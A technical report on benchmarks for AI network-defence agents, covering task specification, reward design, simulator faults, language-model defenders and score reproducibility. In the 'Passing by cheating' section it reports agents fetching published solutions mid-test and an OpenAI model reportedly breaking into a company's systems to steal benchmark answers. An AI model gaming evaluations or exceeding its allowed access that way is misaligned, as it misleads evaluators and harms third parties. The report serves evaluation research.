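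Because the training and held-out scenarios use the same attacker scripts and network generator, held-out seeds test whether a defender can handle new networks from that generator, but not whether it can handle a new attacker or a different kind of network.

To test a defender against new attackers, designers have to keep at least one attacker out of training. McFadden and colleagues recommend tests against unseen strategies for this reason. The held-out attacker should differ from the training attackers in strategy as well as settings. A defender trained against the version of Wrecker with 48 per cent of the weight on captured machines has learned nearly everything it needs for the version with 64 per cent, so the second version would be a poor test of how it handles unfamiliar attackers.

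Testing defenders on new kinds of network also requires choosing which scenarios to hold out of training. NetForge RL has five scenario families, including ransomware, spying and attacks on industrial equipment, so a team could train a defender on four and test it on the fifth. The families score events differently, and Jankowski warns against comparing their raw rewards. A fair test would therefore compare this defender's score on the fifth family with the score of a defender trained on that family.

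It is also best to change one condition at a time. A team can test the defender first on new seeds with familiar attackers and kinds of network, then with a new attacker, then with a new kind of network, and finally with both. If the team runs only the final test, it cannot tell which change caused a poor score.

Designers also need a third set of scenarios for choosing between versions of a defender. Wolk and colleagues scored each model in their ensemble with the competition's evaluation procedure and used those scores to break ties when the models voted. This did not compromise a hidden test, because the competition's attackers were public. If a team did the same with held-out scenarios, those scenarios would help shape the defender, and its score on them would no longer show how well it handles unfamiliar conditions.

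## Specifying what the defender sees, does and is rewarded for

Two groups can use the same network and attacker and still set their defenders different tasks. One group may show the defender every alert while the other shows it a summary, or one may let the defender move before the attacker and the other after. A benchmark therefore needs a written specification of the observations, the actions and how long they take, the order of moves, the rewards, and when an episode ends. Developers train their defenders assuming that the software follows this specification.

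### The formal specification

Hicks and colleagues describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of repeated decisions made with incomplete information. A POMDP has seven parts, (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ), which the table illustrates with CAGE 2.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the network | Which machines the attacker controls, at what level of access, and where the decoys are |
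| A | The defender's actions | The 145 actions, such as restoring User1 |
| P(s′ ∣ s, a) | The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | If the defender waits, an exploit against User1 usually succeeds |
| R | The rewards | −0.1 per step for a user machine on which the attacker has root access |
| Ω | The possible observations | The patterns that the 52 alert bits can form |
| O(o ∣ s, a) | The probability of observation o, given the state and the action | A successful exploit shows up in the machine's alert bits about 95 per cent of the time |
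| γ | The discount factor | With γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its value |

In this model, everything except the blue agent is part of the environment. The attacker and the ordinary users have no symbols of their own, so their behaviour is included in P. Replacing B-line with Meander changes P, and therefore the task, even if the network and rewards stay the same.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A single observation rarely contains enough information to predict both. In CAGE 4, for example, an alert appears only in the step in which it occurs, so a defender that uses only its latest observation cannot distinguish a machine that raised an alert two steps ago from one that never did. H-MARL Expert solves this by storing each alert until it has dealt with the machine.

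McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers and found that 27 specified the task fully, 35 partly and four not at all. The state space was unclear in 22 papers, the transitions in 18, the actions in 14 and the rewards in 10. Only seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous network defence, so the proportions in this field may differ. The reviewers settled ambiguous cases in a paper's favour, so the true number of incomplete specifications may be higher.

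If a paper omits the sizes of the reward for stopping attacks and the penalty for false alarms, two groups could follow it and train very different defenders, one hasty and one very cautious. If the reward and penalty are both 1 point, the defender should respond whenever an alert is more likely to be real than false. If the penalty is 10 points, it should respond only when it is more than about 91 per cent sure that the alert is real.

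### Observations a real defender could obtain

A simulator stores the true state of every machine, so a designer can easily give the defender observations containing information that no real defender would have, such as a list of compromised machines. Participants in the workshop behind Hicks and colleagues' guidance called such observations "magic". They recommend building observations from the output of monitoring tools, logs and alerts, with realistic noise and delays.

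Tests by Rice and colleagues in CAGE 4 indicate how much the hidden information would help a defender. They used a supervising rule that could replace up to 77 of the KEEP defender's actions per episode with Restores. Against the harsh Wrecker attacker, KEEP alone scored −1,115.65. With a rule based on which machines the attacker controlled, the score rose to −874.27. With a similar rule based only on the defender's alerts, it was −1,080.73, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

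The alerts were a poor guide to which machines the attacker controlled. The second rule marked a machine when an alert named it and removed the mark once the defender had dealt with the machine. On average, the attacker controlled 28 per cent of the marked machines, compared with 20 per cent of all the machines the defenders were protecting. About half of the machines the attacker controlled were unmarked.

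An observation can also contain too little information. A defender that receives one bit per machine cannot read a log as a human analyst can. McFadden and colleagues tested the effect of a small loss of detail in Link, a program that learns to attack websites. Its original observation used the same value for several page elements, so the agent could not always see what its last action had changed. Giving each element its own value increased the observation from 47 numbers to 53, and the share of vulnerabilities found rose from 75.2 to 85.3 per cent over 20 runs. The 95 per cent intervals overlap (59.4 to 90.9 and 76.7 to 94.0), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

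Some missing information is unavoidable, so the specification should explain how the defender copes with it. The defender can receive several recent observations at once, or use a neural network with a memory. McFadden and colleagues found that 20 of the 66 papers clearly failed to deal with missing information, and another 20 partially failed. Eight of those 40 acknowledged the problem but did nothing about it.

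### Coarse and fine actions

A coarse action such as "block this traffic" leaves the details to the testbed. A fine action makes the defender choose the device, the rule and its position in the rule list. Fine actions are closer to an administrator's work and can expose mistakes that coarse ones hide. In the COHORT experiments, for example, language-model agents often wrote a valid traffic rule but put it in the wrong place.

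Fine-grained actions also increase the number of choices, which slows learning. In CAGE 2, eight types of decoy on 13 hosts account for 104 of the 145 actions. MiniCAGE avoids this by using one decoy action per host, but its defenders no longer have to learn which decoy suits which machine. Hicks and colleagues suggest starting with coarse actions and adding detail in stages, checking each action against what it does on real software.

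They also recommend masking, which removes actions that make no sense in the current state so that the defender does not waste training time on them. The specification has to include the mask, because the mask can matter more than the learning method. Rice and colleagues point to HC-MARL, a CAGE 4 defender with several layers of agents. In its developers' own tests, it scored −146.2 with a mask based on signs of compromise. Without the mask, it scored −388.5 and lost its entire lead over the defenders it was compared with.

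Researchers comparing defenders should therefore give each one the same information and actions. McFadden and colleagues also recommend testing an agent that picks its actions at random, to show how much of a trained agent's score comes from the available actions and how much from learning. By their count, 33 of the 66 papers adequately separated these two effects.

### Sparse and engineered rewards

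An engineered reward has many terms, and their relative sizes determine how much of one event offsets another. Hicks and colleagues give an example in which the defender loses 2 points when the attacker compromises a host, loses 1 for restoring a host and gains 0.1 for doing nothing. Under this rule, 20 steps of doing nothing make up for one compromised machine, whether it is an office computer or the server the whole organisation depends on. A defender will learn to make that trade if it raises the score, even though the designer may not have intended it.

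Hicks and colleagues prefer sparse rewards, which come from only a few events that clearly matter to the defence. Sparse rewards leave the defender freer to find its own strategy. Their usual drawback is that an agent may act for a long time without reward and so learn nothing. This is less of a problem in network defence, because an episode starts with a healthy network and the agent receives a signal as soon as it fails to keep the network healthy. Hicks and colleagues still warn that designers have to balance sparsity against stable learning.

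TTCP defines the CAGE 4 reward in three tables of penalties, one for each phase of a military mission, with separate values for each part of the network. When a user's task fails in Operational Zone A, the defender loses 1 point in the first phase and 10 points while that zone's mission is active. The defender can cause this penalty by restoring a machine, because users cannot work on it during the restore.

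### When the software departs from the specification

A complete specification helps only if the code follows it. Emerson and colleagues found faults in the original CAGE 2 software that affected actions, rewards and observations.

Some actions did not work as specified. The software identified a decoy for vsftpd, a file-transfer program, as a decoy for the Apache web server. The defender could not remove another decoy, Femitter, after placing it. Some attacks also failed on machines that should have been vulnerable to them. A defender trained on this software would learn which decoys work in the faulty program rather than under the rules.

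The penalty was supposed to depend on the number of hosts the attacker had exploited, but only certain types of exploit triggered it reliably. A defender could therefore learn to ignore the other types. The observations also sometimes failed to show that the attacker had exploited a host, which made the detection rate much lower on certain hosts.

Emerson and colleagues think the faults probably influenced the strategies defenders learned, but do not measure the effect on scores. Their repaired version changes the task, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the original.

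### Time steps and the order of moves

On a real network, attackers, users and defenders all act at the same time, while a POMDP divides events into steps. The specification should state how much real time a step represents, because this changes what the discount factor γ means. In the Swedish range, a step lasts 30 seconds, so 100 steps are 50 minutes. If a step lasted one second, a defender with the same γ would discount an event 100 seconds away as heavily as one 50 minutes away in the Swedish range.

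Most benchmarks also end an episode after a fixed number of steps, so the defender never experiences what happens later. Hicks and colleagues note that some attackers wait months or years inside a network before they strike, and advise designers to justify episode length instead of choosing it by habit. For problems involving such attackers, they suggest a task with no fixed end. They also cite R3ACE, a platform where events occur in continuous time, although its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

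McFadden and colleagues tested the effect of turn order in MiniCAGE, where the defender normally moves first. They trained defenders with each order and with a random order, then tested every defender under all three conditions. The table gives average scores with 95 per cent intervals.

| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first | Tested with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
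| Attacker first | −15.8 (−16.7 to −14.8) | −21.0 (−23.1 to −19.0) | −18.3 (−19.6 to −17.0) |
| Defender first | −72.7 (−79.9 to −65.6) | −17.2 (−17.7 to −16.7) | −45.5 (−49.0 to −42.0) |
| Random order | −28.4 (−31.2 to −25.6) | −19.9 (−20.6 to −19.2) | −24.6 (−26.2 to −22.9) |

The defender trained to move first scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. The defender trained to move second lost only about 5 points when the order changed.

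A likely reason for this difference is that the Remove action works only until the attacker gains root access. A defender that moves first can see a break-in and use Remove before the attacker's next move. If the attacker moves first, it gains root access before Remove takes effect, and the defender wastes its turn. A defender trained under this harder condition has to rely on decoys or Restore, which work in either order.

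At least in this experiment, training the defender always to move second, the less favourable order, worked better than training it with a random order, even when the test order was also random. In that test, the defender trained to move second scored −18.3 and the one trained with a random order scored −24.6.

The result means that a defender trained in MiniCAGE's usual order might do much worse in the original CAGE 2 software if an escalation there takes precedence over a Remove, as the Alan Turing Institute's guide describes. Emerson and colleagues could have missed this when they compared the two programs, because the scripted defenders they describe used Restore, decoys or no action, but not Remove.

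### Orders to a busy agent in CAGE 4

Actions in CAGE 2 take one step. In CAGE 4, blocking traffic takes one step, analysing a machine or placing a decoy takes two, Remove takes three and Restore takes five. Under TTCP's rules, agents "must wait until their action is completed" before choosing another, and they cannot cancel an action.

The software does not enforce this rule. It accepts an order from an agent at every step and, if the agent is still busy, discards the order without an error message. Rice and colleagues also found that every Restore order loses the team 1 point, including discarded ones. The published reward tables do not list this penalty.

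In the following timeline, the defender has no information that it has to wait. It orders a Restore on machine A and then observes an alert on machine B.

| Step | Order | What happens | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Restore A | The restoration of A begins | 1 |
| 11 | Restore B | The software discards the order | 1 |
| 12 | Restore B | The software discards the order | 1 |
| 13 | None | The restoration of A continues | 0 |
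| 14 | Analyse B | The software discards the order, and the restoration of A ends | 0 |
| 15 | Restore B | The restoration of B begins and lasts until step 19 | 1 |

The defender loses 4 points for two restorations, while a defender that waited would lose 2. If the defender had assumed its order at step 11 worked, it might not have tried again at step 15, and the attacker could have stayed on machine B.

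A defender that uses only the documented observation cannot easily notice any of this. The observation covers up to 16 machines in a subnet and includes the firewall settings, but it does not show when the agent is busy, so the defender would have to keep track of how long each of its own actions takes. The log does not help the defender's developers either, because it records a discarded order as Sleep, the action that does nothing.

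### What the discarded orders cost

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their developers added code that reads the busy state from elsewhere in the simulator. Rice and colleagues disabled this code and ran each defender for 100 episodes against the standard attacker.

| Defender | Check on | Check off | Points lost | Discarded Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 | 102.58 |
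| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 | 145.98 |

The penalty explains all of H-MARL Expert's loss. In each of the 100 episodes, the simulator carried out the same actions with the checks on as with them off, so the network was unaffected. The penalty also explains KEEP's loss, apart from a difference that is within the range of chance. The two defenders are 50.89 points apart with the checks on and 4.49 points apart with them off.

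The charge also affects defenders that wait. KEEP orders about 77 Restores per episode, which account for 41.4 per cent of its total loss. H-MARL Expert orders about 37, which account for 27.3 per cent of its loss. H-MARL Expert's total loss is 50.89 points smaller than KEEP's, and 40.3 of those points come from ordering fewer Restores. Readers who know only the published reward tables might mistake this lead for much better protection of the users' work.

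In the most extreme case, Rice and colleagues used a supervising rule that ordered a Restore whenever it detected a compromised machine. The first version sent about 402 orders per episode, of which the simulator carried out about 74, and scored −520.29. The second version waited until the agent was free before sending each order. It produced the same actions on the network as the first in all 100 episodes but scored −192.84.

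The software can also discard orders that the defence needed. Against Wrecker, Rice and colleagues tested a rule that left at least 32 steps between its orders to the same agent. When the rule did not wait for an agent to be free, only 60.5 per cent of its orders to KEEP's agents took effect, and 35.8 per cent of those to H-MARL Expert's. Waiting improved the scores by 172.7 and 316.3 points respectively, of which the charge explains only 11.8 and 20.9. Most of the rest probably comes from the missing restorations, made worse because the rule paused for 32 steps even after an order failed.

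The discarded orders also misled Rice and colleagues. At first, supervision appeared to recover 48.7 per cent of the extra damage that Wrecker did to KEEP, but only 14.0 per cent for H-MARL Expert, so they concluded that H-MARL Expert was harder to supervise. In fact, its agents had been busy more often, so more of their orders were discarded. When the rule waited until agents were free, the figures were 67.3 and 58.7 per cent, with overlapping intervals.

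### Actions that take time in training

Long actions also complicate training, because the algorithm has to decide which action earned each reward. The standard method credits an action that lasts d steps with

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_d

and discounts everything after it by γᵈ. KEEP's training code works differently. It skips the steps in which an agent is busy, credits the rewards from those steps to the agent's next decision, and discounts once per decision regardless of how long the action took.

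Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with and without its busy check, in four pairs of runs. The version trained without the check was ahead in all four pairs after 100 training updates, but behind in all four after 200, 300 and 400. When both versions were tested with the check on after 400 updates, the one trained with it averaged −457.8 and the one trained without it averaged −707.6. Four pairs are too few to be confident about other runs, and the check changes the charges, the steps used for training and the credit for rewards all at once. Still, developers who retrain a defender should state how their code treats busy steps, because the choice may have a large effect.

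### The maintainers' view

The maintainers of CAGE 4 regard discarding orders as intended behaviour. When a user asked in April 2024, the challenge lead replied that the simulator ignores additional actions while a blue agent is carrying one out. Rice and colleagues accept that the design is sound and that the rules tell agents to wait, but they object that the software gives no sign when an agent breaks this rule. They propose that it return an error, include the busy state in the documented observation, and penalise only the Restores it accepts. They also want the penalty added to the published reward tables.

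The maintainers replied to a related report about the Restore penalty that they would probably leave the code alone and update the documentation, because a change would make it impossible to compare agents after the challenge. This concern is reasonable, but it applies more to some proposals than to others. Applying the penalty only to accepted orders would not change the scores of KEEP and H-MARL Expert, since neither sends Restores to busy agents. Adding the busy state to the observation would change the input to existing defenders, so their developers would have to adapt them or keep using the old version of the environment.

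## Testing defenders built on language models

A defender in CAGE 2 picks one of 145 numbered actions, whereas a defender built on a language model reads alerts and logs as text and can type any command that its account on the machine allows. Designers have to specify the agent's tools and privileges and what the rules forbid, because they cannot list all such commands in advance or mask the senseless ones.

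Open-ended commands also allow mistakes that a numbered list of actions would rule out. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested language-model defenders against a language-model attacker on emulated networks. Four hours into one session, a defender turned off password logins on its own machine before setting up another way in, locking itself out for the rest of the exercise.

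### The harness

The harness is the software that connects the model to the testbed. It sends the model instructions, a description of its tools and a record of the session so far. The model replies with a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends everything back. This cycle repeats until the model signals it has finished or reaches a limit.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness has to shorten the record of a long session. In sessions of more than eight hours, the harness used by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues dropped passwords and scan results from its summaries, and the attacker repeated work. In the same way, a defender could lose track of which machines it had cleaned.

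The harness's effect on a score is hard to measure. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, report that pairing a harness with a suitable model can raise scores by a factor of 2.6. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, which makes both the winning harness (CAI) and its model (alias1). This pair played 20-minute matches against four rivals, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, on two machines that the team rates as very easy. Each rival used a different model, so the matches cannot separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. The factor of 2.6 also compares the winner's best scores from four matches with each rival's scores from one. On average, the winner took 69.6 per cent of the points and the next best took 42.6 per cent, a factor of 1.6.

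Changing the harness sometimes makes no difference. In an attack exercise with 27 flags (hidden pieces of text that prove an agent got in), Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 flags whether or not it could start helper agents. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which evaluates models on incident analysis, suggests that newer models may need less support from the harness.

### Limits and model versions

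Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. Most tests limit tokens, time or money, which restricts what they can detect. CAIBench matches last 20 minutes. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened test network in late 2026, its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. None of the successful runs would have succeeded within a 20-minute limit.

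Under a time limit, a model gets fewer turns if its provider's servers are slow that day. A token limit avoids this, but different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A dollar limit allows more work whenever prices fall. Published results should therefore include the time, tokens and dollars used, whichever one the test limits.

Hosted models create a further problem because they run on their developer's computers, and the developer can update or withdraw them. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in three of its ten runs. A newer version with the same name completed it in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts per version are too few to rule out chance as the cause of the difference, but a reader who knew only the model's name could not tell that the results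 came from different versions.

Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because another group can keep a copy, but they are usually less capable. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that they were 6 to 10 months behind the best hosted models in cyber tasks. A later evaluation found a smaller gap, but AISI warned that this did not predict whether downloadable models would match the more recent jumps in capability.

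The exercises can also become unavailable. Hack The Box, a commercial training company, closed Battlegrounds, its live attack-and-defence service. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that nobody can now reproduce the research that relied on it.

### What to record for a rerun

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, dates of the runs, sampling settings, and whether safety filters were on |
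| Harness | Code version, full instructions, tools, number of agents, and how it shortens long records |
| Starting position | The passwords, network maps and privileges that each side receives, and any head start |
| Limits | Time, tokens, money and number of steps, with the prices at the time |
| Outside contact | Internet access and every message from a human operator |
| Results | Every run, including those that crashed, with all commands and their output |

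Details of how a test is run can decide its result. On the most realistic networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defender received full documentation, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. The researchers wrote the defender's instructions while working with Claude Opus 4.6, then gave the same instructions to a smaller model, which may have needed more explicit ones. During some long sessions, the attacker paused and an operator told it to continue. In one exercise, 8 of 10 runs with an earlier Claude model ended early because of lost connections or frozen tools.

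When a model is no longer available, other groups cannot rerun the agent, but they can use the full record of commands to check whether the agent cheated, or to rescore the old runs if someone finds a fault in the success check. Even with a complete record, a rerun may differ from the original because a model can choose different commands each time, so teams have to repeat their runs.

### Answering questions about security

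The tests that need the fewest resources consist of questions for a model to answer, with no network to defend. CAIBench uses three question sets, SecEval, CyberMetric and CTIBench, which cover general security knowledge and threat intelligence. A Python script marks the answers. The five models that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested scored between 61 and 89 per cent on the various parts.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues contrast these scores with a success rate of 20 to 40 per cent in live attack-and-defence matches, and conclude that models' knowledge exceeds their practical ability. The conclusion may be right, but this comparison is poor evidence for it, because the success rate is the share of machines on which a model beat its opponent. Two teams cannot both win more than half of their matches against each other, however skilled they are, and 40 to 50 per cent of these contests were ties.

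A better comparison uses tasks that a model either solves or fails. Alias1 answered 89 per cent of the CyberMetric questions correctly but solved only 31 per cent of the hacking puzzles in Cybench. The size of that gap still depends on how hard the questions and puzzles are. Knowledge scores can help rule out a model that lacks basic information, but they are little evidence of whether it can defend a network.

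### Investigating alerts and logs

Much defensive work is deciding which alerts deserve attention. Three benchmarks test this, and they differ mainly in how much of the evidence the agent has to find.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Security logs that it can search | Answer questions about an incident |
| SIABench | For triage, an alert and a selected recording of network traffic | Decide whether the alert is real |
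| ALERT-BENCH | One alert and a live system for searching logs | Decide whether to pass the alert on for further investigation |

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark that comes closest to an analyst's daily work. An agent that looks in the wrong logs can reach the wrong verdict even if it would have understood the right logs. The study compares five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning.

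SIABench, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tests triage on 135 alerts from two existing datasets. The first supplied 50 real attacks and 50 false alarms, and the second supplied five real attacks and 30 false alarms. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms and most of the real attacks. Because the second set has only five attacks, missing one lowers the detection rate for that set by 20 percentage points.

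The even split in the first set also makes triage look easier than it is. When attacks are as rare as they were during the DNS flood in the Thales gym, an agent that passes on only 5 per cent of false alarms still passes on several of them for every real attack.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite CTIBench and CyberSOCEval, another defensive benchmark, as evidence that models trained to reason at length improve less in security than in mathematics or programming.

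These tests measure skills that a live defender needs, but the agent's verdict does not affect a network, so it cannot cut off a user or leave an attacker time to reach the next machine.

### Defending a running service

In CAIBench's attack-and-defence matches, two teams receive identical copies of a vulnerable service. Each team has one agent that attacks and one that defends. The defender may repair the software, but it may not change passwords, block all connections or move the flags. A program checks each service every 60 seconds.

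| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Service works and its flags are intact | +13 per check |
| Service is down or only partly working | −5 per check |
| Flags are missing or altered | −10 |
| Team captures a user-level flag | +100 |
| Team captures an administrator-level flag | +200 |

These rules penalise a defender that protects a service by shutting it down. But a team earns at most about 260 points for keeping a service running for the full 20 minutes, less than the 300 it earns for capturing both of its opponent's flags. A defender that does nothing can also earn the full 260, because stealing a flag does not alter it. The theft appears only in the other team's score, so readers need both scores to judge the defence.

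GPT-5 beat alias1 on four of ten machines, lost on two and tied on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, alias1 won on three, lost on two and tied on five. Services often failed during the matches, and a failed check does not show whether the attacker or the defender's own repair broke the service. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones could do much better.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran longer tests on whole networks. They used MHBench, an open-source emulated range, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and a 60-minute limit. The table shows the results when the same model was also the defender.

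| Defence | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines | Cost of defence, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | – |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 | $1.85 to $2.30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| One agent that controls every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

A single agent with control of the whole network was as effective as 30 separate agents and cost about a fiftieth as much. But on the larger network, both defences worked by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The score counts only flags, so a defence that may also have stopped the organisation's work gets full marks. CAIBench's checks, or the availability penalty in the Swedish range, would have exposed this.

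The published defence rates are also flawed because they count every flag the attacker did not capture as defended, including the ten it missed when there was no defender. An agent on one database server therefore receives a defence rate of 33 per cent, although the attacker captured 20 flags with or without it.

### Live defence on realistic networks

The same team used two private exercises from the company CYBER RANGES, which are scored by the number of machines on which the attacker gains full control. Without a defender, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines on a business network in 4 hours 11 minutes. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took six machines in 12 hours 9 minutes and still gained control of the network's central accounts.

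Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe this as a 45 per cent reduction, but they compare one defended session with whichever of two undefended sessions went better for the attacker. In the other undefended session, the attacker took six machines, the same number as in the defended one, although crashed workstations held it back. More sessions would be needed to tell how much the defender contributed.

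On a military exercise network, the attacker took over no machines when either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, was defending. Opus 4.6 noticed the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls, and watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. The researchers credit its perfect score mainly to strong passwords and login limits that were already in place.

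The protections don't fully explain the result, because they were also in place when nobody was defending, and the attacker still took three machines in a first session of about four hours. Some of the difference between the defended and undefended runs may be luck. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and a quieter one would probably be harder to detect.

### How much of the material tests attack

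Most public hands-on tests of language models in security measure how well they attack. CAIBench describes its range exercises as testing skills including network defence and incident response, but every result it reports for them comes from an attacking agent. Only CAIBench's ten attack-and-defence machines require an agent to protect a running service.

AISI's ranges also test attackers. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute began building its own ranges partly because public hacking puzzles represented defensive monitoring poorly. But when AISI evaluated open-weight models in 2026, its ranges still had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

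Attack tests can help designers choose a strong opponent for a defender, but they do not measure whether a model would detect that opponent in time or stop it without harming ordinary users.

### Exposure in training data

A model may pass a public task because the answer was in its training data. Many of CAIBench's puzzles and range machines come from public websites, while Alias Robotics developed the attack-and-defence machines itself. SIABench takes some of its alerts from CIC-IDS2017, a labelled dataset that has been public for years.

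The size of the effect is hard to establish. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, an attack benchmark, and on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100 per cent on the original and 39.0 per cent on the rebuilt version. Exposure could explain the gap, but so could harder vulnerabilities in the rebuilt version. Testing an older model, trained before either set existed, would help to separate these explanations, because exposure could not affect its scores.

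New tasks reduce the risk that a language model has seen the solutions in training, but only until someone publishes them. Designers can keep some tasks private, but then outsiders cannot check them for faults. Replacing the tasks regularly makes scores from different years harder to compare.

### Passing by cheating

An agent with internet access can look up answers during a test, even if it never saw them in training. In the 27-flag exercise, a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents appeared to capture 19 flags. The researchers then found that the agents had fetched published solutions, and could confirm only 14 flags as the team's own work. In July 2026, according to the software developer Simon Willison, an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems to steal a security benchmark's answers.

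Cheating by the attacker can also invalidate a test of the defender. In an early experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, both agents ran on the same management machine. The attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords, and used the passwords to bypass the defences. The defender's poor result came from this fault in the testbed, so the researchers moved the agents to separate machines.

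After finding the copied solutions, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added a rule against cheating to the agent's instructions, and report that this reduced the problem. Because the rule works only if the agent follows it, they also recommend cutting off network access or tracking where each answer came from.

### How quickly tests are exhausted

A test can no longer rank the best agents once they nearly always pass it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a rise in success on hacking puzzles from 6 to over 75 per cent within twenty months. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100 per cent success in two categories of single attack tasks, where OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 and 85 per cent. In a third category, evading detection, the average rose only from 51 to 52 per cent.

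Cyber ranges have remained unsolved for only slightly longer. The Last Ones, a range built by AISI, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A person would need an estimated 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, and AISI reports that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts.

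AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took experts five months, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research domains. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on individual machines. The designers planted no route for an attacker to find. An agent starts with network access but no account, and must gain administrative control of the research domain's Windows systems.

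AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in the first round of results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Pass rate therefore no longer distinguishes the two newer models, but they still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, both more than two and a half times the medians for GPT-6.2 Astra.

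Several conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, had no real users and lacked one Windows protection that did not work well on the virtual machines. No person or AI agent responded to the attacks. The results show that these models can defeat a well-configured network that nobody is defending, but not how they would perform against a live defender.

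Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that adding defenders built on language models would keep ranges useful for longer, because attackers and defenders would improve together. But each score then depends on the opponent's exact version, so changing the attacker changes the test. A live opponent also does not guarantee that a test stays difficult. On MHBench, Opus 4.6 and the much smaller alias2-mini both prevented every flag capture with the two strongest defences, so the flag count already does not distinguish these defenders.

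## Measuring a score that another group can reproduce

Even when the network, attacker and rules are fixed, a defender's score changes from one run to the next. To reproduce a score, another group needs to know how much it varies and why. The causes are of three kinds, and repeating a test measures only the effects of those that vary between runs.

| What changes between runs | What the spread in scores measures |
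|---|---|
| Environment seed | How much harder some episodes are than others, because of the network layout and the random choices of the attacker and users |
| Policy seed | How much the defender's own random choices affect its score |
| Training seed | How much one trained copy of a defender differs from another |

Many trained defenders have a policy that gives each action a probability. In sampling mode, the software draws an action at random according to those probabilities, while in greedy mode it always takes the most probable one. The choice of mode can change the score greatly. When Rice and colleagues ran the same trained KEEP model on the same 100 CAGE 4 episodes, it scored −187.32 in sampling mode and −552.22 in greedy mode.

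Fixing a seed removes one source of variation but does not show how large it is. In *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents in a robot simulator, five training runs with the same seed produced identical agents. Five runs with different seeds produced an average score of 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7 per cent of the average. The identical runs show that another group could repeat the training exactly, but only the runs with different seeds show how much that group's score might differ if it trained its own agent with a new seed.

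### From a set of scores to an interval

Suppose a team runs n independent tests and gets the scores X₁ to Xₙ, with average X̄. The standard deviation, s, measures how far a single score typically lies from the average:

s = √[Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)² / (n − 1)]

The standard error, SE = s/√n, estimates how much the average would typically vary if the team repeated the whole set. A 95 per cent confidence interval is X̄ ± t × SE. The multiplier t is larger for small sets because a few scores give only a rough estimate of s. It is 4.30 for three scores, 3.18 for four and 1.98 for 100. If many teams repeated the experiment and calculated an interval this way, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true average.

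*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these formulas but warns that scores in this field are often lopsided, with a few extreme results. For such scores it recommends the bootstrap, in which a computer draws thousands of new sets from the recorded scores, allowing repeats, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of their averages.

Rice and colleagues reproduced KEEP by running the released model four times on the same 100 environment seeds, changing only the policy seed. The four runs averaged −187.32, −196.09, −198.44 and −183.51. These averages have a mean of −191.34, a standard deviation of 7.08 and a standard error of 3.54, which gives a 95% confidence interval of −191.34 ± 11.27, or −202.61 to −180.07. The published score of −193.68 lies inside this interval.

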